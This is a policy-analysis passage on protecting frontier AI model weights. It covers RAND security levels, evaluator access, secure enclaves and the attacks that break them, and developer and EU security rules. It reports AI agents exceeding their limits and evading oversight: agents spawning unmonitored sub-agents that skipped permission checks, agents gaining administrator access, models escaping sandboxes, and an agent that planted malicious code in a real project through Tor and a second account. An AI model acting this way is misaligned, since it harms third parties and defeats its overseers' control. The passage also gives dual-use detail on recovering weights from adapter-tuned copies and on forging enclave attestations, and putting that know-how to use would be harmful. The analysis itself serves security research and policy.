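The SL3 rules on copying are another obstacle. Several people must approve each full copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, and the copy must stay within the developer's access control system. RAND also requires any supplier that could access sensitive material to be as secure as the developer. A transfer could arguably meet these conditions if the developer controlled access to the recipient's machines, but the recipient would then lose much of the independence it wanted from having its own copy.

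SL4 bans third-party access to the weights, so better security at the laboratory doesn't help. The ban seems to conflict with RAND's list of places where models need protection, which includes on-premises deployment. For SL5, RAND resolves the conflict with a tamper-proof device that a customer could keep on its premises without being able to read the weights inside.

Hurel and colleagues recommend a mandatory check of an evaluator's security before it receives any access. If the developer transfers the weights, it would have to keep checking until the last copy was gone, because the evaluator may later change its servers, lose its security specialist or move the files.

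At SL1, a careful outside laboratory may be no easier to steal from than the developer, so the transfer mainly adds another target. At SL2, the laboratory becomes the weakest point if researchers keep the weights on laptops or log in with passwords alone. At SL3 and above, a copy at an ordinary university is almost certainly the easiest one to steal.

### Tracing a leaked copy

A developer can mark each recipient's copy by hiding a different pattern of tiny changes in the weights. Five yes-or-no marks can tell 32 recipients apart, although a practical scheme would repeat them many times so that they survive rounding and further training. If a copy turns up in public, the developer can use the pattern to find out whose copy it was.

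Marking each recipient's copy differently would help investigate a leak like LLaMA's, but it wouldn't get the files back. Investigators could tell whose copy leaked, but not whether that laboratory sold it or suffered a break-in. Recipients can also compare their copies to see where the weights differ and try to remove the marks.

Marks that let the developer trace a stolen copy probably deter careless or disgruntled researchers, who have a career to lose. They do little against a state agency, which has strong reasons to keep a stolen model secret, because the developer has to see a copy to trace it.

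Hurel and colleagues also list watermarking the model's output among their defences against model theft. This may help a developer recognise text that a competitor has collected for distillation. But a thief who has the weights chooses the software that runs them, and can leave out any watermark that the developer's software adds.

### Recovering the original from altered copies

A developer could also send out only altered versions of the weights, such as ones trained to lack certain dangerous skills. Anyone who steals an altered version can still run it. If the developer makes the changes by merging adapters into the weights, a thief who collects several versions may also be able to recover the original weights.

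Suppose three laboratories each receive a version with a different adapter:

**W₁** = **W** + **B₁A₁**

**W₂** = **W** + **B₂A₂**

**W₃** = **W** + **B₃A₃**

Subtracting one version from another cancels the original matrix, **W**, and leaves only the adapters' changes. **W₁** − **W₂** contains the first and second changes, and **W₁** − **W₃** contains the first and third. At rank 16, each adapter changes the matrix in 16 independent directions, so each difference has 32. If the adapters are unrelated, the two differences share 16 directions, which belong to the first adapter. The thief can use them to calculate the first adapter's change, **B₁A₁**, and subtract it from **W₁** to recover **W**.

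Rounding errors make this harder in practice, and a thief may need more than three versions. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, recovered earlier weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model Mistral 7B from several tuned versions of each. Their method guesses the original weights, subtracts the guess from each tuned version to estimate its adapter, uses those estimates to improve the guess, and repeats.

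The method relies on each change having a low rank. A developer can avoid it by changing every weight at random, but a thief can reduce random changes by averaging copies, and four are enough to halve them. More of the change would remain after averaging if the changes were larger, but larger changes would also make the model worse and the research less informative, and a copy that is still useful for research is probably still worth stealing.

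### Promises to delete

Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require evaluators to destroy data. A recipient that does so reduces the risk considerably. The laboratory in the example above had a 30 per cent chance of losing the weights in a year. If it holds them for only 20 business days, about 8 per cent of the working year, and the daily risk is constant, the chance falls to about 3 per cent.

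It is hard to verify that every copy of the weights has been destroyed. An inspector can search the servers, read the logs and watch a technician destroy a drive, but none of this proves that nobody made another copy. RAND cites several companies that threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI needed days to find one running version of a model on its own network, and an outside inspector at a university would know far less about where to look.

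Deletion is easiest to verify if the recipient follows the SL3 rules, because each copy required approval and the inspector can check against a list. At SL2, researchers may have made copies that nobody recorded. No inspection can undo a theft that happened while the recipient still had the files.

### When a transfer is worth the risk

The argument for transfer is that researchers with their own copy don't depend on the developer. They can try methods that no interface supports, and the developer can't watch or refuse their experiments, or cut off access when the results are embarrassing. Other teams can repeat the work years later, even if the developer has withdrawn the model. Hawley and Blumenthal partly agree, acknowledging in their letter that a full model allows research and testing that closed systems don't readily permit, and that outsiders may find weaknesses and help to fix them.

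RAND's SL3 limits on interfaces would take away some of this freedom, because they would apply to the laboratory's own researchers too. With an isolated network in a guarded room, the researchers could still run any experiment they liked, and the developer couldn't watch. For a laboratory that can afford it, this may be the best reason to have a copy instead of an account on the developer's servers.

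A transfer is also reasonable if theft would do little harm. RAND sees no value in protecting particular copies of a model that is already public, and much research into methods can use such models. The harm from a leak can also shrink over time. LLaMA was an advanced model in early 2023, but anyone can now download far stronger models for free, so the same leak would matter much less today.

A developer could give researchers older models once better models are public, after checking that the files don't reveal design secrets the developer still uses. This would suit a team developing a new way to look inside models. It wouldn't help evaluators who test a model before release, because they need the newest weights, which are usually the most worth stealing.

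## Secure enclaves: deep access without a copy

Evaluators who need access to a developer's newest weights may not need a readable copy. A secure enclave hides its contents even from the computer's operator. If the weights and the researcher's program are both loaded into one, the researcher can in principle run any experiment both sides have approved and receive the results without receiving the model. Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing, the technique behind enclaves, also protects them while the model runs.

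### How the weights get into an enclave

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain the mechanism in detail. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip.
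2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. An operator who inspects the memory sees only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
3. As the software loads, the system computes a hash of each layer, from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes.
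4. The chip signs these fingerprints. The result is an attestation, a signed proof of which code is running. It includes a fresh number from the developer, so nobody can pass off an old proof as a new one, and a public key for encrypting messages to this particular enclave.
5. The developer compares the fingerprints with those of the software it has approved. Only if they all match does it encrypt the weights for the enclave and send them.

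A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. The best solution is to publish source code that always compiles to an identical file, so that anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. The software must also lock out its own administrators, who could otherwise change the program after the attestation. An enclave's operating system therefore has no remote login, keyboard or screen.

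The developer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which keeps the lowest layers of its software secret, and assume the manufacturer won't conspire with the computer's operator. Models also need GPUs, and NVIDIA has extended the protection to its own GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's system, calls it proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

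### Keeping secrets on both sides

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. A developer that sees the questions may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model's score then means little. A developer can read any question sent through its API.

Two parties can use an enclave to hide their data from each other if they agree beforehand on the program it will run. In a classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. Each checks the program and its attestation, then enters their wealth. The program outputs who is richer and deletes everything else. If one of them rents the enclave, the only extra power they gain is the ability to switch it off.

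An AI evaluation is harder because the code may be secret as well. The developer's program for running the model can reveal its design, and the evaluator's program can reveal the test method. Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code, provided the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can then approve code it can't fully read, knowing the hidden parts can't send the questions out.

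### The trials of 2024 and 2026

OpenMined, a non-profit, develops PySyft, the software that handles these submissions and approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a first trial in 2024, which used public material in place of secrets. The 2026 pilot used real secrets.

| | 2024 trial | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Parties besides OpenMined | Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute | Google, the audit institute AVERI, the benchmark organisation MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
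| Model | GPT-2, which is public | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret |
| Test material | Five rows of a biology dataset | Unused prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate safety benchmark; a separate private set from Singapore |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 and an Intel processor in Google's cloud |
| What the enclave computed | The model's answers | The model's answers |
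| What remained impractical | Hiding the model's architecture; quick approval; clusters of GPUs | Inspecting all of Google's code; rebuilding the operating system independently; clusters of GPUs |

The 2024 trial took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the rest agreeing on the computation, even though everyone was on the same call. In 2026, legal agreements and code review were again the main obstacle. Trask and colleagues, citing NVIDIA, put the loss of computing speed at under 5 per cent.

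AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score.

Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states without qualification that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. The technical paper qualifies this claim. Some of Google's proprietary code handled the prompts, and AVERI could not inspect that code. Google's own services also checked the attestation. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it.

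The pilot is limited evidence about weight theft because Google owned both the model and the cloud, so it didn't test whether an enclave protects weights from an operator who might want to steal them. The evaluators also received only the model's answers, which is query access. The 2024 team suggested adding NNsight, the tool for reading and changing activations, but neither trial gave researchers access to a model's internals. Deep access to a closed model through an enclave is a plausible next step, but nobody appears to have reported trying it.

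### Room for a frontier-size model

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, less than a tenth of what a one-terabyte model needs. Larger models need several GPUs, and the H100 is poorly suited to such setups. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) points out that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor its direct links to other GPUs. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds both protections.

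Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much this protection slows one machine with eight B200 GPUs by running the same models with it on and off. A model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so eight have about 1.46 terabytes. A one-terabyte model would fit on one such machine, with over 400 gigabytes left for its working data.

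Models with several trillion weights may need more than one machine. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure multi-machine setups, which Trask and colleagues call the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of traffic between GPUs in a large cluster could itself reveal something about the model.

Deep access may also be slower than these figures suggest. With the protection on, each instruction to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer, so it is fastest to record a whole step of the computation and submit it at once. In a synthetic test, that kept the slowdown to 4 per cent, while submitting operations one by one made each step 2.4 times as long. A researcher who stops the model at every layer to read or overwrite activations would probably see a slowdown closer to 2.4 times. That is bearable for a few thousand prompts but could add a lot of time to a long experiment.

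### Confidential computing in RAND's scheme

RAND lists confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark, with the qualification "when available". The experts agreed in mid-2024 that it was the strategic next step but not yet ready for production. For models that fit on one machine, speed is no longer a good reason to delay adopting it. Commercial use is growing too. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing enclaves to keep users' prompts private.

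A developer could have reason to adopt enclaves before SL4, because they also hide the weights from its own administrators, and insiders enter RAND's threat model at SL3. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that a developer may want to keep weights from part of its own organisation.

Two of RAND's attack vectors bear directly on what an enclave leaves open:

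| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

In an enclave, side channels include patterns in the encrypted memory itself. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack listed in a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, extracted model weights from these patterns.

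The weights can also leak through the results. An enclave runs whatever code the parties have approved, and if that code returns unlimited activations, a researcher can calculate the weights from them. RAND's limits on interfaces and output are therefore as necessary with an enclave as without one.

Mutual secrecy makes those limits harder to enforce. RAND's SL3 benchmark requires the developer to monitor queries, but Google was not supposed to see AVERI's prompts or the answers. A developer could instead have both sides approve a monitoring program that runs inside the enclave, and cap how many bytes can leave it. Ten thousand answers of 1,000 tokens each carry at most about 20 megabytes, or 0.002 per cent of a one-terabyte model. A cap at that size would allow the evaluation but let almost none of the weights out, even if the reviewers had missed something in the code.

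### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

In 2025, three research projects broke enclaves by putting a small device called an interposer between a memory module and the computer. An interposer lets an attacker observe or alter the traffic between the processor and its memory. In 2026, another team broke an AMD enclave using software alone.

| Attack | Affected products | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| WireTap and Battering RAM (2025) | Processors with DDR4 memory, an older type | Interposers costing $50 to $1,000 |
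| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, on servers with DDR5 memory; NVIDIA's GPU attestation | Under $1,000 |
| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse (2026) | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | None, as the attack uses only software |

Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) attributes WireTap to Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM to KU Leuven and Birmingham. Of the three attacks, TEE.fail is the most important for AI because it works on current servers. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their interposer from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must take control of the operating system's kernel, and that the attack takes three minutes.

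The weakness is that the processors encrypt memory deterministically. The same data in the same place always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. Chuang and colleagues used this to extract a key used to prove that Intel enclaves are genuine, from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date. With that key they could forge attestations for any computer. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running programs without any protection.

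Forged attestations are especially dangerous for model weights. If a developer sends weights to any machine with a valid attestation, a thief could present an unprotected computer as an enclave and receive the whole model. To forge the attestation, the thief would need a key from only one genuine machine, which could be anywhere.

Intel and AMD consider these attacks out of scope because they never promised full protection against someone with physical access. SecurityWeek reports that both companies published advisories, but according to SC Media, neither plans to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through an update. Researchers who build on enclaves often exclude such attacks too. For example, *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about large models, excludes attacks on the memory connection and the physical swapping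 of GPUs.

That exclusion doesn't cover the software attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how its research team extracted the secret seed that an EPYC Milan processor uses to derive its attestation key. Milan is an older model, but a developer that accepts attestations from it can no longer be sure they are genuine.

### Whether the cheap attacks undermine RAND's scores

RAND's experts gave amateurs, lone professionals and criminal gangs at most a 20 per cent chance of penetrating hardware security. The equipment for TEE.fail now fits even an amateur's budget of $1,000. But an amateur would still have to reach the server inside a guarded data centre, open it and take over its operating system, so a score of 1 remains reasonable.

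The same score looks too low for OC3, because that class includes insiders. A technician who maintains the servers may be able to open one without arousing suspicion, and an accomplice with administrator rights could provide control of the operating system. Developers should therefore probably worry about attacks on enclave hardware starting at SL3, one level earlier than RAND's scores imply.

The score is of little use to the developer if the attacker already holds the machine. As the host, the attacker can install any operating system, open the case and try again after a failure, with no guards to avoid. The remaining barrier is technical skill, and published research lowers it because repeating an attack is easier than inventing one.

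### Why location decides the risk

In the developer's own data centre, an enclave adds a layer to the existing guards, access controls and output limits. A thief has to get past all of these and then break the enclave. If the enclave fails, the weights are still as well protected as they were without it. Outside researchers can work remotely, without coming near the hardware. At SL3 and SL4, the weakest point is more likely to be the approved code or its reviewers than the chip.

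A commercial cloud can offer similar protection if the developer knows where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some enclave users now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors from an approved list. Either measure would stop a thief from using a stolen key to pass off a home computer as an enclave. A developer should insist on one of them before sending weights to an enclave outside its own buildings.

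Neither measure helps much at a researcher's site, where an attacker can reach the approved processor. An enclave there is still better than an unprotected copy, since a hacker who takes over the server remotely can't simply read the weights, but physical attacks remain a problem. In the earlier example, a criminal group had a 30 per cent chance of stealing a copy from a laboratory in a year and a 2 per cent chance of stealing one from the developer. If an enclave stopped half the successful attacks on the laboratory, the laboratory's risk would still be 15 per cent. The enclave would have to stop 14 out of 15 to match the developer's risk.

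At SL2, an enclave could make a careful laboratory an acceptable host, because the main threats come over the network. At SL3, one dishonest laboratory employee with physical access and control of the server may be enough to steal the weights, so the laboratory probably remains the weakest point. At SL4, RAND bans third-party access, which rules out the arrangement. The tamper-proof device that RAND envisages for customers at SL5 would have to withstand attacks by its own host, and TEE.fail shows that current Intel and AMD servers can't do that.

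## The security and the outside access that rules and developers require

RAND's benchmarks are advice, while a developer's obligations come from the law and from the policies it publishes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has the fullest rules on both weight security and outside evaluation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that following the Code is voluntary, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code.

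### The EU's security goal

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors" and reflect what the developer's models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon.

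Outside criminals and insiders make up RAND's OC3 class, so the minimum goal resembles SL3. The third group is open-ended because each developer decides which attackers it expects. A developer that expects a foreign intelligence agency to go after its weights should arguably aim for SL4. The chapter also includes a general principle that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art". This pushes developers with weaker security towards the best current practice, but it doesn't help against states if nobody in the industry can stop them.

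ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* requires developers to check the backgrounds of employees and contractors who can read or change unreleased weights, or who might reasonably obtain such access. Developers must also train staff to recognise insider threats, sandbox models so that they can't easily copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. Independent outsiders must regularly review the developer's security. Under these rules, an evaluator would probably need a background check to open weight files, but probably not if they only send queries.

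A model is exempt from the security commitment if the weights of a more capable model are already public. This exemption is consistent with the argument for giving researchers older models, since a thief would gain little by stealing them.

### The EU's terms for evaluators

The Code also requires signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators. They may skip this if the model is no riskier than one they have already assessed, or if they search for evaluators early and find nobody suitable. Evaluation teams should get the access their tests need, which can include activations, gradients, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safety measures. The deepest access on this list is white-box access, which Charnock and colleagues call AL3. The Code gives 20 business days as an example of adequate time for an evaluation.

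The Code leaves developers to reconcile this access with the Security Goal. They should consider the security risks that access creates and protect the evaluation accordingly, and evaluators need suitable information security too. The Code doesn't match kinds of access to classes of attacker. For monitoring after release, it lists access through an API, on the developer's premises, on hardware the developer supplies, and by public download of the weights. It doesn't rank these options by risk, although an API alone hardly helps a thief and a public download gives anyone the weights.

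Two signatories with the same Security Goal could therefore treat the same request differently, and both could call their decision appropriate. One might refuse to share gradients on security grounds, while the other might share them through an unlimited interface that lets a thief calculate the weights.

The European Commission can, in principle, settle such disputes. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls since 2 August 2026. Unless it rules on what evaluators must receive, developers will keep interpreting the terms themselves.

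### Anthropic's standard

Anthropic protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is different from RAND's SL3. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic says the standard aims to protect against most attempts to steal weights, including those by cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. This aim excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders".

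Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They are insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. These are the people a thief would most want to bribe. ASL-3 excludes them, while RAND's SL3 covers insiders without this exception, so ASL-3 requires less protection against insiders.

Until May 2025, the exclusion explicitly covered only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic then amended a footnote to exclude any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised, and described this as a minor revision.

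The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that could automate the work of top research teams. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* contrasts this with the older policy, under which Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. Anthropic now argues that some of those promises make sense only if its competitors match them.

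It is unclear how the ASL-3 exclusions relate to the EU Code, which requires a Security Goal that covers insiders. Anthropic says it uses separate documents where the law requires more than its own policy does, so its Security Goal under the Code may be broader than ASL-3.

### Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's standards

Google DeepMind ties its standard more directly to RAND's scale. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the company now aims for "Security Level 2+" against misuse risks, meaning RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. RAND's SL3 adds protection against those same attackers, so the "+" includes much of what separates SL3 from SL2. However, RAND defines a level by which attackers a developer is likely to stop, and adding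 measures against a group is a weaker promise than that.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one of twelve policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, bases its security requirements on a model's capabilities. The April 2025 version requires a set list of security controls for any model that reaches the "High" threshold. At the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified the controls such a model needs. OpenAI doesn't grade these controls by RAND's levels, so it is hard to tell which attackers they are meant to stop.

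The other standards are easier to compare:

| Attacker | EU Code's minimum Security Goal | Anthropic's ASL-3 | Google DeepMind's SL2+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gangs and corporate spies | Covered | Covered, apart from about ten groups | Extra measures |
| Insiders who can't reach systems that process weights | Covered | Covered | Extra measures |
| Insiders who can reach those systems | Covered | Excluded | Extra measures |
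| State programmes aimed at the developer | Covered only if the developer expects them | Excluded | No extra measures mentioned |

### Rules for third parties

Anthropic gives outsiders two different roles. In one, external reviewers assess its risk reports. Under version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they receive a nearly unredacted report and have 30 days to publish comments. They may not have a financial stake in Anthropic or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Reviewers work from documents, so a thief who recruited one would learn secrets but would not gain access to the weights.

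Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a stricter set of practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). By default, agents run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model's API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. Before each evaluation, the evaluators tell the model to try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision. They also check that the tasks are solvable, because agents that can't solve a task often look for other ways to complete it. During the test, a monitor watches the model's reasoning and network activity and ends any run that goes out of bounds.

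These rules mainly protect the rest of the internet from the model, but they also make theft harder, because an agent that takes over the sandbox finds no key there.

### How far developers have got

None of the three developers appears to have published a RAND grade for its current security. In the clearest public statement on the subject, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet defend against sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use newly discovered flaws, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the report on the security blog rud.is. If that is right, no leading developer is at SL4.

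It is harder to say whether they have reached SL3. Of the ten controls Anthropic lists for its weights, hardware security keys belong to RAND's SL2, and requiring a second employee's approval for access to the weights resembles an SL3 measure. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave sensitive environments, but it does so at the network level, whereas SL4 requires limits in hardware. Under two other controls, only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that hold weights, and those systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. A password stolen from an outside researcher would therefore not be enough. The August report redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in practice.

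Some incidents suggest the gaps are large. rud.is describes one in which an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents that skipped permission checks, and monitoring covered none of them. Staff noticed only because one of the agents deleted many other jobs. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026. That access is hard to reconcile with SL3's two independent layers of defence, at least for that part of the network.

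*Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic probably falls short of its own security standard because of its cloud providers. Anthropic runs its models in these companies' data centres, and the post contends that their employees are not "insiders" in any ordinary sense. If so, the exclusion for insiders doesn't apply to them, and ASL-3 security has to stop them too. Commenters disputed this. The answer depends on how "insiders" is defined, and nobody outside Anthropic can settle it without an independent audit.

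Anthropic has improved its security this year. In April it began a company-wide effort because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic says it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Removing standing access is an SL3 measure in RAND's benchmarks. Anthropic was still working on this in 2026, which suggests it had not fully reached SL3 before then.

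### Work towards SL5

Anthropic has tested some of what SL5 would involve. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic (2026) reports that it built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices", including work towards networks with no outside connection. The team mostly measured how much such a system would reduce productivity, and paid less attention to physical security. Anthropic has started to put some of the controls into production and plans to run models in isolated environments soon.

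In May, however, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, and it gave the prototype lower priority than more basic improvements. This was probably sensible if easier routes to the weights were still open. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) lists another candidate project in February, a study of whether confidential computing could cover the whole development of a model. By April the company had instead chosen the prototype and a project to check that a model's outputs come from the right set of weights. Such a check helps against sabotage but not theft.

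The first revision of the SL5 Standard for AI Security gives developers a target, but RAND estimated in 2024 that some of the missing measures might take five years, or until about 2029.

Anthropic's own forecasts leave less time than that. It thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, one of the thresholds at which it recommends SL4 for the industry. It aims to finish most of its current list of security improvements by 1 July 2027, and it has not said that completing the list would bring it to SL4. On this timetable, a model that needs SL4 security could exist well before that security is in place.

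### How AI changes the attackers

RAND's experts scored the attacks in 2024, when attackers relied mostly on human skill. Models have since carried out several of the steps themselves. Anthropic notes that models used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed sandbox during OpenAI's July incident. Finding and exploiting such a flaw used to take considerable expertise.

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, provides another case. In late July it ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models, without the usual safeguards and with internet access. rud.is reports that in ten of these runs a model attacked real targets on the internet. In the most serious one, an agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and hid the code inside a genuine bug fix. It then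 used a second account to make the change look approved. The agent had picked the wrong project, but it used the method of a supply-chain attack, and no human had told it to attack a real target.

AI may help attackers more with the rest of an operation than with finding flaws. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, puts more weight on this other work, which AI lets attackers do faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

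Weak attackers' scores for technical attacks are most likely to rise first, because lack of skill is the main obstacle to those attacks. For example, if AI raised the amateurs' score for exploiting flaws in machine-learning software from 1 to 2, the first level of concern would fall from SL2 to SL1. Scores for newly discovered flaws should rise for the same reason. Scores for bribery and break-ins would change less, since an amateur with an AI model still has little money and no way into the building.

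Small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. Suppose a lone professional has a 30 per cent chance of success at each of three independent steps. The chance of completing all three is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. If AI raises the chance at each step to 50 per cent, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5 per cent, more than four times as high.

RAND's levels remain usable despite this because its classes describe operations rather than people. But if agents can do most of the work of an OC3 operation, many more people can mount one, and a developer at SL2 will face such operations more often.

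Model extraction is the least predictable case. An AI system that is good at mathematics might find the missing method for recovering a model's inner layers. A rise in the criminal gangs' score from 1 to 2 would be enough to make extraction a concern at SL3.

Defenders have the same tools as attackers, and Anthropic uses its own models to look for weaknesses in its sandboxes. Even so, according to rud.is, it expects attackers to improve faster than its defences. It also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes other routes, such as distillation and accounts under false names. Anthropic (2026) describes the invitation-only Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. They have identical weights, so anyone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model's.

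### What an exclusion means for researchers

A developer whose security standard excludes state attackers promises no protection against them, whether or not it admits outside researchers. It therefore can't justify refusing an evaluator by saying that it would otherwise be safe from foreign intelligence agencies. It can still argue that the evaluator would increase the existing risk, but then it should compare that increase with the risk from its own staff, vendors and cloud providers.

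The exclusion of insiders affects researchers more directly. Under ASL-3, an evaluator who sends queries from outside is an ordinary outsider, and Anthropic aims to stop a criminal who takes over the evaluator's account from reaching the weights. If Anthropic counted evaluators as insiders and let this one request temporary access to a system that processes weights, the evaluator would become a "sophisticated insider". ASL-3 would then not cover theft by the evaluator, or presumably by a gang that bribed them.

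A developer that wants to give outsiders this kind of access therefore can't rely on ASL-3 or a similar standard to make it safe. It would need to apply the insider defences of RAND's SL3 to those outsiders, even if the rest of the company hasn't reached SL3.

### The dispute over access

Developers got their best argument for caution on 30 July 2026, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests. An outside organisation had run the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models until it had new rules. Earlier, in April, contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also reports. The key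 worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks.

In both cases the weak point was a system that outsiders used or ran, and every new partner adds more such systems. No weights were lost. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks the most worrying use of the stolen key would have been distillation, which also requires only queries. The incidents therefore support tighter rules for evaluators' sandboxes and keys, but they provide little evidence about access to activations or about researchers on the premises.

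Evaluators can answer that developers already trust other outsiders after less scrutiny. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's vendors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biology, in roughly 133 million exchanges. Only the vendors had vetted these people. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught, so nobody noticed for eleven months. A few dozen screened evaluators would be a small addition to the outsiders who had this access.

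Outsiders also find weaknesses that the developer has missed. The METR researcher who tested Anthropic's monitoring of its agents early in 2026 discovered several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. Fixing the vulnerabilities that evaluators find makes the weights safer, and this benefit can outweigh the risk created by giving an evaluator an account.

There is also some evidence that deeper access is workable. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. That is still black-box access, however. Theft is harder to prevent when researchers can see activations, run their own code or hold copies of the weights, so developers have good security reasons to limit those kinds of access. Their security reasons for withholding queries,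 written reasoning or documents are much weaker, since the main risks there are distillation and leaked secrets.

Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support deeper access for independent evaluators. It will cover what access evaluators need, who should fund them and how to protect their independence. If it also matched each kind of access to a security level, regulators could use it to fill the gap in the EU Code.
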